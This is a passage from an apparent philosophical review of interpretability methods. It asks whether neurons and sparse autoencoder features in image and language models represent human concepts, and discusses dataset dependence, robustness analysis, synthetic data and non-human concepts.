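Later papers interpret the study in different ways. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes the neurons' apparent meanings as artefacts of a particular dataset, which would mean that the neuron represents none of the concepts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) attributes the conflicting results to subtle polysemanticity, which would mean that the neuron responds to several of them. The results for random directions favour the first interpretation, because nothing in training would particularly lead a random direction to respond to questions about songs. They do not rule out the second, because a random direction can overlap slightly with the directions of many concepts.

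*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) tries to avoid the problem by using the Pile, a collection of many text datasets, and studying only neurons associated with a particular next token. For each neuron it examined, the examples that activated the neuron most strongly came from at least two of the Pile's datasets. The paper acknowledges that a neuron could still be misleading if its strongest activations occurred in only one kind of text.

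*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that many sparse autoencoder features in the language model Gemma 2 9B were less active on a second body of text than on the Pile. Those that were active were about as interpretable on both. However, similar interpretability scores do not show whether the features' interpretations stayed the same. BERT's neurons were also interpretable on each dataset, but their interpretations changed between datasets.

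### More varied examples and chosen counterexamples

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. The interpretation can also depend on which examples are chosen within a dataset. *FADE* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that descriptions based only on a feature's strongest activations are often too narrow, and that a random sample of activating examples covers more of what the feature responds to.

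Generated texts can expose a wrong description that fits all the original examples. *SAEExplainer* discusses a feature earlier described as responding to third-person singular verbs. New texts based on that description did not activate the feature. It actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the original examples could not have shown that the description was too broad.

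Such tests can eliminate any rival that makes a difference to some input the researcher can produce. But someone has to think of the rival first, or happen to include an example that rules it out. A researcher who does not suspect colour may add a thousand photographs of basketballs without including a pumpkin. Concept activation vectors allow this kind of correction because, as Räz notes, users can in principle add any number and variety of examples. But no number of examples will separate the two descriptions of the triangles, or rabbits from undetached rabbit parts.

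### Agreement between methods

Räz also recommends robustness analysis, which began in population biology. Researchers apply several imperfect but independent methods and have more confidence in a result that all of them reach. Räz thinks that feature visualisation and concept activation vectors are independent enough, because only feature visualisation depends on optimising an image. He acknowledges that agreement cannot finally confirm a concept and that its value depends on the quality of the methods.

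Agreement is only useful if the methods make different mistakes. Suppose each of two methods identifies the wrong concept in 20 per cent of cases. Both are wrong in only 4 per cent of cases if their errors are independent, but they may be wrong in the same 20 per cent if the errors come from a shared dataset in which only basketballs are orange. Räz's two methods also rely on people with the same vocabulary. Someone who sees an airplane in a generated image will probably choose ordinary photographs of airplanes as examples, so a unit that responds to any winged tube would pass both tests as an airplane unit.

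Descriptions based on a feature's outputs offer a more independent check. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) describes a feature that had seemed "dead", meaning that no input activated it. A description based on the words associated with the feature's output mentioned gaming, players and game mechanics, and the researchers used it to find inputs that did activate the feature. The feature's output must therefore be related to the inputs that activate it, but this does not establish exactly where the feature's extension ends.

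Repeating a single method is a weaker check. *Position* (2025) argues that research on sparse autoencoders should aim for consistent features across training runs, because otherwise explanations are hard to replicate and researchers have to interpret each new dictionary from scratch. Consistency would show that a feature does not depend on the random starting values, but two runs on the same data could still learn the same misleading pattern from it.

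Interventions can also support two explanations equally well, which Davies and Khakzar call the Rashomon effect. If removing information about property A changes a model's behaviour in the same way as removing information about property B, the experiment cannot show which of the two the model was using.

### Relations between concepts

Räz finds some evidence that networks represent inferential relations, which he counts as part of a concept's meaning. For example, one image network learned to detect airplanes while learning to classify airfields and hangars. Feature visualisation also suggests that networks build a car detector from detectors for windows, bodies and wheels. He cautiously concludes that networks may acquire information that is not purely extensional.

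The airfield example provides less support than it seems to. If "airplane" and "tube with wings" have the same extension E in the data, they have the same overlap with every other set F, because both overlaps are |E ∩ F|. A detector of winged tubes would be just as useful for recognising airfields as an airplane detector. A researcher therefore can't resolve the ambiguity with relations measured by counting examples.

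Two concepts that apply to exactly the same examples can still differ in how networks compute them. One network might recognise equilateral triangles by comparing side lengths, and another by comparing angles. Their output units would activate for exactly the same triangles, but the networks would use different intermediate values. A researcher could distinguish the two concepts by identifying those values, but not by comparing the outputs.

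That requires reliable labels for the intermediate values, which researchers usually identify from examples too. If all the labels could change together, the problem would resemble Putnam's permutations, but in an image network the known meaning of the input pixels limits how far the labels can change. The practical obstacle is tracing the computation through a large network.

It is also unclear how many inferential relations a network must capture to have a concept. Freiesleben reports Florian Boge's view that networks develop only "functional concept proxies", which play a concept's inferential role in certain contexts but do not capture its meaning or its relations to other concepts. Räz requires only some inferential relations, so Räz and Boge could agree on what a network does and still disagree on whether it has the concept.

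### Data with known concepts

Räz's last suggestion is to create synthetic data with labels for intermediate concepts, such as body parts and textures, as well as for the classes the network learns to predict. Researchers could then use these data to test the methods. In physics, researchers can already use simulated data to check whether a network respects higher-level properties such as the conservation of energy.

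A researcher can design synthetic data to remove coincidences. For example, a dataset with equal numbers of orange basketballs, grey basketballs, orange cubes and grey cubes makes shape and colour uncorrelated. But k independent yes-or-no properties have 2^k combinations, so covering every combination of twenty properties once takes more than a million pictures. In practice, a researcher has to choose which coincidences to remove.

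The designer knows which concepts generated the data, but not which ones the network learned. A network might distinguish the cubes by a single sharp corner, which may not be among the labelled concepts. The list may therefore still omit the concepts the network uses, and Räz considers finding a principled way to choose which concepts to label a major challenge. A method that works on simple generated pictures may also fail on photographs, where concepts are less clearly separated.

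### Whether success requires human concepts

People often prefer the familiar label because the network succeeds at its task, and they assume that success requires the same concepts people use for that task. Freiesleben rejects this inference. Training scores a network on its outputs, and different internal features can produce the same outputs.

In Freiesleben's example, a network that distinguishes sweaters from shoes could rely on their shapes, on the sweater texture, or on cues that people also use, such as shoelaces. It could even rely on accidents of the dataset, such as the background. He also mentions a network that may have distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the pictures. Success on a set of examples is also agreement on a partial extension, and it leaves the same kind of ambiguity.

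Some evidence suggests that networks learn more than accidental features. Researchers often reuse parts of a trained network for a new task and get excellent results with little additional data. Freiesleben accepts that this shows the features are reliable and general, but the sweater texture may also be reliable and general. Concept activation vectors provide more direct evidence. They suggest that one image network used the colour red to recognise fire engines and that another associated aprons with women. But these concepts are defined by the examples researchers choose, so Räz's objection applies to them too.

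Chris Olah and colleagues go further and claim that certain tasks require a universal set of concepts. Adversarial examples, such as the altered image of a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon, are evidence against the view that networks learn all and only human concepts. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human and some non-human concepts. He speculates that the useful concepts people do not use far outnumber the ones they do.

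The boundary between human and non-human concepts can shift. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. On this definition, the sweater texture could become a human concept once researchers learned to recognise and discuss it. People may therefore be able to understand a concept that is currently non-human.

People also succeed with different concepts. Räz discusses work by Zaslavsky and colleagues on languages that divide the same range of colours into different numbers of categories. These systems closely match theoretical solutions to a trade-off between describing colours accurately and using few categories. Changing the number of categories changes the whole division, including the extensions of the remaining colour terms. Networks with different capacities might similarly draw different boundaries while performing well.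 The comparison is only suggestive, because researchers dispute whether this trade-off explains what networks learn.

Freiesleben's evidence comes mainly from networks trained to classify. He expects generative models to be more promising, since producing an image or a text requires a richer set of concepts than classifying one. Training on a wider range of tasks should also rule out more rival concepts. A network that only has to recognise airfields may never need to distinguish an airplane from a winged tube, but one that also has to answer questions about how many passengers each can carry does need to distinguish them.
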